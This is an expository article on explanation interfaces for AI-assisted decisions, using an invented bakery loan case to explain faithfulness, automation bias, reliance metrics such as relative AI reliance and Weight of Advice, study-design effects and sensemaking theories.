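# Explanation interfaces for AI-assisted decisions and how users make sense of machine outputs

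## What an explanation interface is and where it sits in a decision

An explanation interface is everything a decision aid shows with its answer to help a person judge or use that answer, and the controls for exploring it. It can include reasons, similar past cases, a confidence figure, sources, alternatives or a record of steps. An AI-assisted decision is one a person makes after seeing an AI system's output on the case. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, sorts what such aids show into the prediction itself, information about that prediction (how uncertain it is, why the model made it) and information about the model as a whole, such as the data it learned from. Some designs withhold the prediction to leave as much of the decision as possible to the person.

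Chromik and colleagues, whom *Fiper* (2024) quotes, use a narrower definition that counts only the outputs of an explainable-AI system that the user can interact with directly. The wider definition suits the study of decisions better, because a person about to act looks at the whole screen, and a bare percentage may influence them more than the reasons printed under it. The most important question is whether people decide better with the display than without it, because they can like it, trust it and feel that they understand it without deciding any better.

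### A loan application

In an invented example, the owner of a small bakery asks a bank for £20,000 to replace an oven. A model trained on the bank's past loans estimates a 31% risk that she will default. The bank's threshold for refusal is 20%, so the loan officer's screen shows "refuse". A panel beside it gives reasons: two missed card payments in the past year, high debt relative to income, and only 14 months at her current address. The officer also has a letter from the applicant, which the model never received, explaining that she missed the payments while she was in hospital. The officer can refuse, approve, or offer a smaller loan.

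Errors can enter before the model runs. If a clerk typed the bakery's monthly takings into the box for yearly income, every later step will use the wrong figure, and the panel will show a meaningless debt ratio. The model can also be wrong when the inputs are correct, for instance because it learned from loans that the bank made during a recession. Of 100 borrowers with a true risk of 31%, about 69 will repay, so it takes many outcomes, not just one, to show that the model's estimates are off.

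The display can add errors of its own. The 20% cut-off turns an estimate into an instruction, and the officer may not realise that this step comes from bank policy rather than the model. The panel may list reasons that did not drive the score, or leave out the one that did. The officer may then accept a refusal that is wrong, overrule one that is right, or give the letter more weight than it deserves. Even an officer who correctly judges that a refusal is wrong may let it stand if the queue is long and every override needs a manager's signature.

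The bank eventually learns whether an applicant repays, but only if it lends to her. Its records therefore can't show which refusals were wrong, and nobody corrects the officer or the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, include the same gap in their example of a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy. Without the biopsy, nobody observes whether the patient has the disease, so the paper gives that choice a fixed score between the scores for a correct biopsy and a needless one.

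### The basic terms

The 31% is the model's prediction, an estimate of something nobody yet knows. "Refuse" is the recommendation, the action the system proposes. The same prediction would have led to the opposite recommendation at a bank with a cut-off of 35%. Confidence is the system's estimate of how reliable its output is, and people easily mix it up with the prediction when both are percentages. A model may have data on thousands of similar bakeries and place the risk very close to 31%, or it may give 31% as the middle of a range from 10% to 60%.

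An explanation of a decision gives the reasons for that particular outcome. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) distinguishes this from a general account of how a system works, and proposes that an explanation should let an observer tell how far a given input determined or influenced the output. The officer might ask what the main factors were, or whether the score would have changed without the missed payments. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. If the model gave no weight to the applicant's short time at one address, citing it as a reason is unfaithful, even if it is true and a sensible ground for caution.

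Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a model's output, whereas trust is an attitude. An officer who distrusts the model but follows it because an override takes forty minutes is still relying on it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one.

### Understanding the model, judging the output, making the decision

The panel could help the officer understand how the model works, judge whether this refusal is right, or decide what to do about the bakery. These are different kinds of help, though they are easily confused. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and found that their measures fell into the same three groups: whether people can predict the model's output, tell when it is wrong, and reach the right answer themselves.

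Someone who can predict the model's outputs may still be unable to find the right answer or spot the model's mistakes. Most methods compute the explanation from the model alone, so it can show what the model does but provides no evidence about whether the model is right beyond what the prediction already provides. Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who sorts texts by topic without knowing any human language. Highlighting the word "basketball" teaches the alien that the model connects this string with the sports category. The alien can then guess some of the model's outputs, but it still doesn't know what sport is and cannot catch a mistake. Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that, if the prediction is already the best the model can give, an explanation doesn't help a person who knows nothing about the task and has seen the prediction get closer to the right answer.

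Something similar can happen to experts. Turek describes a study in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. They could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition itself. The slides give no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear.

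The panel can help because the loan officer knows something about lending. "Two missed payments" prompts the officer to check the letter, which gives a reason to doubt the score. The panel shows the officer where to apply that knowledge but adds no new evidence about the applicant, so the result can only be as good as what the officer knows. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for spotting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as an important sign of a fake. The word was informative because paid writers had produced the fakes for Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would find that clue absurd and suspect an error, so a user who went by intuition would have thrown out good predictions. In the paper's own experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when the explanation fitted their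 intuitions, which is not the same as agreeing more often when the model was right.

Guo and colleagues arrive at a related limit from the opposite end, with an imaginary user who knows everything worth knowing. This user knows how often each combination of file, prediction and explanation goes with each true state of the world, and always takes the action with the best expected payoff. Write R(X) for the average payoff this user can get from the file X, and R(∅) for the payoff from the best single action applied to everybody, such as refusing every applicant. The difference, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain by telling the cases apart. Now add the prediction ŷ and the explanation z:

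R(X, ŷ, z) = R(X, ŷ)

The explanation adds no information to the file and the prediction, because the software computed it from them. In an example with hospital records and chest X-rays, the possible gain R(X) − R(∅) was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R(∅). Without the file, the explanations offered much less of that gain. Explanations that showed similar past cases offered more of it than those that scored individual features.

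Unlike the ideal user, real officers do not know the full statistics, and a bank may hide some of the model's inputs from them, in which case the panel does give them new information. Even so, the two arguments together imply that an explanation can help only people who have useful information but do not make full use of it, because the alien has no knowledge to apply to an explanation and the ideal user has nothing left to gain. Experiments can test whether it does help them by measuring what Guo and colleagues call the behavioural value of the explanation, which is the change in decision quality that showing it causes. They cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which adding an explanation brought no significant improvement.

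Judging the output and making the decision amount to the same thing when there are only two possible answers, since a loan officer who knows that "refuse" is wrong also knows that "lend" is right. The two tasks differ when a smaller loan is also possible, because the officer can correctly reject the refusal and then choose a bad amount.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own searching and checking, and it often results in overreliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that names two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person wrongly follows the system's instruction. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The loan officer commits the first by refusing the bakery without opening the letter, and the second by passing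 a forged payslip in an application that the model scored as safe. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias, when an officer checks everything carefully and still comes to the wrong view.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, measured both errors in an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight task. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed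 all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, so taking the aid away would have been a poor remedy. They also underrated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%, but still followed its wrong instructions. Lowering people's opinion of a system may therefore do little to make them check it.

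These were students using a joystick, with seconds to respond. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A loan officer with sixty files to review may face similar competition, unlike one who has a whole afternoon for a single file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with current AI tools too, including in medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse".

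### From MYCIN to agents

The idea of asking a machine for its reasons is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program, advised physicians on infections by chaining if-then rules supplied by experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command that printed the current rule in programming code. The team realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question, so they built a translator. Later versions let the user type WHY and HOW to ask for an explanation.

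*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) includes a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays the rule behind the question. The program has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW shows where an earlier fact came from, and for one fact that the user supplied, the reply is "You said so".

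Such answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they came from a record of the rules that the program had applied. They did not explain why a rule was true. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to justify its rules, so a physician could follow every step without finding out whether 0.8 was a good number. The team also had mixed aims. The retrospective lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as reasons to explain, and the last two concern getting people to use the system and agree with it. In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable system. This is evidence of what physicians wanted, but not of whether explanations would have helped them treat patients better.

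Modern machine learning systems no longer have rules that people can read. In May 2017 DARPA launched a four-year programme to make learned models explainable, with 11 teams working on models and interfaces. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its intended audience as a "user with a task" who wants to know, among other things, when the system fails and how to correct an error. One of the programme's strategies was to probe a black box from outside and infer a simpler model of its behaviour. The simpler model is only an approximation, so its explanations may not be faithful to the original. The programme was right to plan separate measures for satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. Its studies involved about 12,700 participants. Turek reports that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance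 only on tasks that were hard enough and helped more when the AI was wrong. This last finding is hard to reconcile with the experiments behind a warning in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) that explanations can increase overreliance, though the same paper adds that they reduce it when checking the output is easy.

A language model generates its explanation as text, the same way it generates its answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation reports what produced the answer. The text is also fluent, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. If the loan officer saw a paragraph like this instead of the panel, the quality of the writing might persuade them, rather than anything about the bakery.

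Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and making choices along the way. With an agent, the officer may get a finished credit report instead of a score, with the accounts analysed and a refusal letter ready to sign. The 31% is now one line among hundreds, and the clerk's mix-up of monthly and yearly income may be in a spreadsheet that the officer never opens. The agent also depends on the outputs of other software. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in code rely too much on a conventional scanner when it reports that code is safe. It also tests whether remedies developed for people, such as committing to a view before seeing the scanner's result, help the models. If an agent makes this kind of mistake with the bakery's accounts, it does so before the officer has seen anything.

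## Measuring whether people rely on the right outputs

A bank can use 1,000 past loans to test whether its officers follow the model when the model is right. The bank hides the outcomes, shows officers each file with the model's output, and counts a decision as right if the officer lends to someone who repaid or refuses someone who defaulted. The test covers only applicants the bank accepted.

### Two rates behind one score

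Let a be the share of outputs that are right and p the share of those right outputs that officers accept. Let r be the error recovery rate, the share of wrong outputs that officers reject and replace with the right answer. An officer can reach the right decision by accepting a right output, which happens in a·p of all cases, or by recovering from a wrong one, which happens in (1 − a)·r. Therefore:

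assisted accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·r

Suppose the model is right in 800 of the 1,000 cases. With interface A, officers accept 90% of the right outputs and correct 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 720 + 80 = 800 right decisions. With interface B, they accept 95% and correct 20%, which makes 760 + 40 = 800. The totals are equal, but officers using B correct half as many of the model's errors.

The difference matters once the model gets worse, for instance in a recession unlike anything in its data. If the model is right in only 600 cases and the officers' habits stay the same, A gives 540 + 160 = 700 right decisions and B gives 570 + 80 = 650. If the model improves to 900, A gives 850 and B gives 875.

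To beat the model alone, assisted accuracy has to exceed a. Subtracting a·p from both sides of a·p + (1 − a)·r > a leaves:

(1 − a)·r > a·(1 − p)

To do better than the model alone, officers must correct more of its errors than they introduce by rejecting its right outputs. When the model is right 80% of the time, officers using A correct 80 errors and introduce 80, and officers using B correct 40 and introduce 40, so the bank would do as well by letting the model decide. This gets harder as models improve. If a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, officers who reject a tenth of its right outputs introduce 95 errors and have only 50 to correct, so they would do worse than the model even if they caught every one.

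Complementary performance also requires officers to get more cases right with the model than they would alone. If they would get 720 right alone, interface A leaves the bank worse off in the recession, even though officers using it get 700 right and the model alone gets 600.

A rise in accuracy is weak evidence that people have become better at judging outputs. If a model is right 80% of the time and officers accept 70% of its outputs at random, they will get 62% of yes-or-no cases right. If they accept 90% at random, they will get 74% right. Schoeffer et al. make this point formally in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, and add that two changes to an interface can raise accuracy equally even when one makes people accept more outputs and the other makes them accept fewer.

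An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it is worth separating results for right and wrong advice. Written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

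### What the person thought first

The rate p gives officers credit for agreeing with outputs that they would have reached anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and letting people revise it afterwards. Suppose an officer works through 100 loan files this way:

| Officer's first answer | Model's output | Cases | Right in the end |
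|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 60 | 60 |
| wrong | right | 20 | 8 |
| right | wrong | 10 | 7 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is how often the person ends up with the correct answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. Here that is 8 of 20 cases, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps a correct first answer when the advice is wrong, here 7 of 10 cases, or 70%. Both measures leave out the 70 cases in which the officer and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence there.

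The same table gives very different figures for overreliance, depending on the definition. The officer accepted 13 of the model's 20 wrong outputs, or 65%. Schemmer and colleagues' definition counts only cases in which wrong advice displaced a right answer, which happened in three of the ten cases where it could have, or 30%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how 22 experiments measured reliance, gives a formula that divides the same three cases by all 30 disagreements, which makes 10%. Ten of the reviewed experiments used the first kind of definition and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, so it is risky to compare overreliance rates across papers without checking what each one divided by.

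Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, who each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's verdict, and the others also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it. Relative AI reliance was higher with highlights (38.87%) than without them (29.59%), a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69.45% with highlights and 71.87% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

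The paper interprets the figure of about 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this is doubtful. When participants without highlights disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. With highlights, the figures were 39% and 31%. This wider gap is better evidence for the highlights than either measure alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), by contrast, example-based explanations were associated with higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, and with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The same pattern would appear if people shown examples simply switched to the model's answer more often, whether or not it was right.

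When the output is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards it:

Weight of Advice = (final − initial) / (shown − initial)

An officer who first puts the bakery's risk at 21%, sees the model's 31% and settles on 26% has moved 5 of the 10 percentage points toward the model's estimate, which gives a Weight of Advice of 0.5. Ignoring the model would give 0, and adopting its figure would give 1. The measure is undefined if the officer's first estimate matches the model's. It also doesn't measure whether moving was wise, because if the true risk was 21%, any movement toward the model's figure made the estimate worse.

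### Following too seldom, or in the wrong cases

The officer in the table got 75 cases right and the model alone would have got 80, which suggests that the officer should follow the model more often. Yet 13 of the officer's 25 mistakes came from accepting wrong outputs and 12 from rejecting right ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute such contradictions to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, under which each acceptance is judged by whether the output turned out to be right. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker.

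This ideal decision-maker resembles the all-knowing user in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, but sees the officer's first answer as well as the file and the model's output, and has to choose between the two answers. The reliance level, γ, is how often someone ends up with the model's answer when it differs from the first answer:

γ = Pr(final answer = model's answer | model's answer ≠ first answer)

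The officer followed the model in 11 of the 30 disagreements (eight times rightly and three times wrongly), so γ is 37%.

Now suppose that 14 of those 30 files contained a letter from the applicant, which the model never received. In these, the officer's first answer was right ten times and the model four times. In the 16 files without a letter, the model was always right. The framework then needs four scores:

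- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the model and always keeping the first answer. Here it is 80.
- The benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's score. Following the model in the 16 files without a letter and the officer in the other 14 gets 26 disagreements right, which makes 86 with the 60 cases that both had right.
- The score Rᵐ is the best that anyone could do with the officer's own reliance level. Someone who could follow the model only 11 times would do so in files without a letter, and would get 81.
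- The officer's actual score, B, is 75.

The reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀), and the discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀). The denominator is the most that combining the two sets of answers could add, which here is six cases. The officer loses five cases by following the model too rarely (in 37% of disagreements, when the ideal is 53%) and six by following it in the wrong files. Telling officers how accurate the model is might reduce the first loss, but reducing the second would require something that draws their attention to the letter.

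For a bank, the scores should be payoffs rather than counts of right answers. A 20% cut-off makes sense only if a default costs about four times what a repaid loan earns, so an interface that prevents a few defaults may be worth having even if it leads to fewer right decisions.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments and found results that the original analyses had missed. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. The experiment therefore could not have shown much complementary performance, whatever explanations it used. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from the US law school admission test, participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from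 following it on the wrong questions, so an interface that only made participants more sceptical would have helped little.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with hotel reviews. If each case occurs only once in the data, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows how it turned out, so some of the measured discrimination loss is bad luck that no person could have avoided. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark for their main results, then checked them against a stricter one that groups similar cases, and their conclusions held. The framework also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the model's, so it does not cover a loan officer who rejects both and offers a smaller loan.

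### How the design of a study shapes its result

Many studies ask people to predict what the AI will say, or to rate how much they like and trust it, instead of measuring their decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such results hold for real decisions. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above some percentage. Its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One group of 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, and 62% of them preferred the version with similar meals. A separate group of 102 had to judge the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's help. Among those who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists.

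In the real task, Buçinca and colleagues found that participants preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with similar meals. In a follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that having to talk made people think harder about the explanations. If so, think-aloud studies, a common way of testing interfaces, change the behaviour they are meant to observe.

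In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust ratings correlated with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report less trust, and one explained that they "didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Designing for high trust ratings might therefore discourage people from checking the evidence.

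The length of a session may also affect how often people accept wrong outputs. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 people read 50 short biographies and name each person's occupation with a model's help. Every block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction. For people who did all 50 in one sitting, the share who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. They also spent less time on each biography as they went on.

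Tiredness could explain this rise, but so could growing trust in a model that is usually right. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues split the blocks into ten short sessions, at least an hour apart, for some participants. This made no clear difference, but some participants complained about the number of sessions, so they may have been just as tired. The study had too few participants to settle the question. Either way, it would be a mistake to dismiss the rise as a laboratory artefact, because a loan officer with sixty files to review also faces a long run of similar cases.

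Researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong. The model in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86% accurate, but they picked the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong, because 16 ordinary reviews would have contained only about two errors, too few to measure how people respond to them. This choice affects how people compare with the model. Participants' final answers were 54% correct without highlights and 56% with them, slightly better than the model's 50%. If they relied on the model in the same way at its usual accuracy, they would score roughly 65% and 67%, while anyone who simply followed the model would score 86%. This estimate assumes that people's first answers were equally good whether the model was right or wrong. Reporting p and r separately lets readers repeat the calculation with the error rate at their own workplace, though people who encounter fewer errors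 may also look for them less.

The most awkward choice is whether to ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that showing advice together with the question gives participants less reason to engage, and can make overreliance look higher than it would be among people already working on a problem. Its experiment therefore asked participants for answers both before and after the advice, and paid them for correct answers at both stages. But having to answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think before they accept advice, so it may change the behaviour the study is trying to measure.

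Guo and colleagues found signs of this in their third reanalysis, of a study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original paper reported no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the advice and people who saw it immediately. In the reanalysis, answering first brought the reliance level, or how often people followed the advice, closer to the ideal. Discrimination loss was slightly higher, so people were no better at choosing when to follow the advice.

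Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review asked people for an answer before showing them the model's, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does the same. Most evidence on appropriate reliance therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer, whereas the loan officer's screen shows "refuse" from the start. A bank with a screen like that could measure p and r without asking for first answers, and could have a separate group of officers decide the same files without the model to find out how well they do unaided. It could not calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, which need answers from the same person before and after seeing the model's output.

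The review also found that 20 of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen experiments reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. An interface that makes people reject more outputs, both good and bad, will look like an improvement in a study that counts only the bad outputs they accept.

### When no answer is objectively right

All of these measures of appropriate reliance require a known right answer, which many questions don't have. For example, the bank might ask a language model how lenient to be with a borrower who fell ill, and the answer depends partly on what the bank owes its customers. Raees and Papangelis note that nearly all current metrics come from classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop metrics for generated text.

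Researchers can still measure influence without an answer key, using Weight of Advice or the rate at which people switch. They can also assign the advice at random, so that half of the officers see a case for leniency and half see a case for strictness. The gap between the two groups' decisions shows how much the advice changed them, but not whether it made them better. For personal and moral advice, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies which AI advisors people choose when the advisors vary in how they match the person's decision and the values behind it. These choices can show whether people care about the reasoning or only about hearing their own conclusion, but an advisor that shares a person's values may still give bad advice.

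Experienced officers could also grade the decisions without knowing which ones had involved the model. Their grades would measure agreement with professional opinion, which may be wrong, and the bank should check how often the graders agree with one another before relying on the grades. Parts of an open-ended output may still have right answers. A refusal letter can be worded in many ways, but it is wrong if it gives the bakery's monthly takings as its yearly income. A researcher can plant that mistake and count how many officers correct it before they sign.

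## What users do to make sense of a machine output

If half the officers correct a planted mistake, we can't tell from that count what the other half were thinking when they signed. Some may not have looked at the income figure, while others may have noticed it was odd and found a reason to accept it. A change to the screen that helps the first group may not help the second. Researchers call this thinking sensemaking, which means fitting information into an account of the situation that is good enough to act on, and revising the account when it fails. Three influential theories of sensemaking predate current AI systems, and they differ on when people stop looking.

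### Three theories

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) summarises seven properties of sensemaking that the organisational theorist Karl Weick listed in a 1995 book. People interpret events in ways that protect their sense of who they are. They give meaning to things after the fact, and their own actions create part of the situation they are interpreting. They do this with an audience in mind, in the middle of other work, and from a few cues that stand in for the whole. They settle for a plausible story rather than an accurate one. *Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024) retells one of Weick's cases, the Mann Gulch wildfire, in which firefighters thought the danger was less serious once they learned that colleagues had stopped for dinner.

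Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, were more interested in what the work costs. They followed a team at Xerox that had to write one training course covering 21 laser printers, each with 10 to 20 documents. The team designed a form with slots for such things as a part's function and the ways it could fail, and filled it in from the manuals. Some information had no slot, and some could reasonably go in either of two places. Russell and colleagues call such leftovers residue. The residue made the team redesign the form, which went through four versions before a program could use the completed forms to find what the printers had in common. The paper found the same loop in its other case studies: look for a representation, put data into it, change it when data do not fit, and use the result. Its cost is a sum:

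total cost = finding a representation + finding the data + encoding the data + doing the task itself

In the Xerox project, extracting and encoding the data took more than 75% of the time. Russell and colleagues also observe that many of these methods are "anytime" methods, which give the best answer found so far whenever time runs out and improve it if there is more time. Time saved on one step can therefore be used for more work on another.

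According to the data/frame theory, people always begin with some framework, or "frame", however minimal, such as a story, a map or a plan (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006, *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*). The frame determines which facts a person notices, and those facts in turn determine which frame seems to fit. *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), describes how one or two early facts suggest a frame, which the person then elaborates by looking for more facts. When something does not fit, the person may question the frame, preserve it by explaining the mismatch away, compare it with rival frames, or replace it. Someone with no adequate frame has to seek one.

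Sieck and colleagues tested parts of the theory on army information officers and laypeople. In one scenario, Serb students in Kosovo travelled to college by bus under US military escort. When the army withdrew the escort vehicles, daily ridership fell from between 60 and 80 to 10. In the real incident behind the scenario, the students' mothers had stopped them from going. Only three participants guessed this. Among officers with field experience, 23% asked whether someone other than the students was making the decision, compared with 9% of trained novices and 5% of laypeople. Experience seems to have improved participants' questions more than their answers, though the groups were so small that these percentages represent a handful of people. Nine years later, Pontis and Blandford (2016) noted in *Understanding "influence"* that nobody had tested the theory extensively across different kinds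 of task.

### What ends the search

Weick thought that accuracy was welcome but unnecessary. People have too much information to take in, and when they decide, they usually can't tell whether their view will prove accurate, but a good story lets them act. For Russell and colleagues, the search should end when more work would take more time and effort than the gain justifies, so the stopping point depends on the deadline and on what the person counts as a gain. Accuracy can be part of that gain, but only if someone values it. In data/frame theory, people also work with plausible guesses, but an anomaly can reopen the search at any time. Sieck and colleagues use the term "fixation error" for keeping a frame that should be discarded, which makes sense only if some frames are better than others.

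Prochaska and colleagues show how a plausible story can shape the way people interpret evidence. In Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2020, voters noticed that marker pens bled through their ballots. The ballots were meant for such pens and the bleeding did not invalidate any votes, but many people online took it for a plot against conservative voters. Two years later, when counting machines in the same county malfunctioned, people treated the faults as further evidence for much the same story. The researchers coded roughly 1,000 tweets about ten rumours they selected, so the study illustrates how people keep a frame when new facts arrive but can't establish how often this happens.

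The disagreement matters for explanation interfaces because a recommendation with three reasons under it is already a plausible story. If Weick is right, a loan officer who reads "refuse", "two missed payments" and "high debt relative to income" has enough to stop. Russell and colleagues' model allows for a better result, in which the software supplies the representation and the officer uses the time saved to check the figures. But the officer could also move on to the next file, and probably will if the bank rewards speed and never finds out which refusals were wrong. The two theories are compatible if Weick's describes where people tend to stop and Russell and colleagues' describes where it would be best for them to stop.

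### The bakery file, step by step

Suppose the clerk did enter the bakery's monthly takings of £9,000 as its yearly income. Together, the three theories suggest nine things an officer might do to make sense of the resulting refusal.

| Operation | In the bakery case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a mismatch | The file lists £9,000 a year in takings and £12,000 a year in shop rent | Nothing looks odd, so no checking starts |
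| Pick a frame | A business that cannot cover its costs | The word "refuse" suggests the frame before the officer has read the file |
| Select cues | The rent, the missed payments, the debt ratio, the letter about the hospital stay | The officer reads only the reasons on the panel |
| Test the output against own knowledge | A bakery selling £750 of bread a month would have closed long ago | The officer's beliefs about bakeries are wrong |
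| Look for missing evidence | Ask for bank statements | The officer looks only for more grounds to refuse |
| Compare alternatives | A failing business, a sound one whose owner fell ill, or a typing error | The officer considers only one account |
| Keep or replace the frame | The statements show £9,000 arriving every month, so the form is wrong | The officer explains the discrepancy away |
| Act | Correct the figure and run the model again | An override takes too long, so the refusal stands |
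| Justify the act | Record the error and the statements that exposed it | The officer writes reasons to suit the reader and leaves out the doubts |

People don't work through these steps in strict order. A figure looks odd only to someone who expected something else, so the officer must have a rough frame before noticing any mismatch. Comparing alternatives may also send the officer back for more evidence. For example, if the owner's illness caused the trouble, the missed payments should fall within the hospital stay, whereas a failing business would probably have shown falling takings before it.

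Explaining away is the hardest failure to catch because it feels like reasoning. An officer who sees that a shop's takings are lower than its rent might think, "Small shops never declare everything." This is plausible, but it leads the officer to hold a sign of a typing error against the applicant. Sieck and colleagues call such arguments knowledge shields. An officer who knows a lot about small shops may have more of them available, so expertise can help the officer defend a bad frame as well as recognize one.

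Sieck and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kevin Dunbar in which people started from a wrong hypothesis and tried to work out how genes control other genes. Those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never found the mechanism, while those who made it their goal to explain the results that did not fit tended to find it. The participants seem to have chosen their own goals, so the better reasoners may just have chosen the better one. Dunbar found the opposite mistake in a later study of working laboratories, where very experienced scientists sometimes threw out good data that confirmed their hypothesis. A loan officer who habitually overrules the model could likewise dismiss a sound recommendation to refuse a loan.

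The last operation can influence the earlier ones. In Weick's view, people's conclusions depend partly on who they expect will check them. If the bank requires written reasons for every override but none for following the model, an officer needs a defensible story only when disagreeing with it. An officer who also expects to defend a refusal would have a reason to ask for the bank statements either way.

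### Explanations that arrive before the user has thought

Kaur and colleagues derive a claim about AI explanations from each of Weick's properties. They expect people to favour whichever explanation supports their view of themselves. In one of their hypothetical cases, a social media platform removes a post by a woman who opposes COVID-19 vaccination and gives several reasons, including her predicted political affiliation. She accepts that reason and looks no further. A doctor whose post was also removed blames its graphic content, an explanation that leaves the doctor's professional self-image intact. Kaur and colleagues also expect understanding to depend on the user's social setting, the order in which explanations appear, the parts the display highlights and any emotion caused by an interruption. They expect people who have one plausible explanation not to search for the accurate one.

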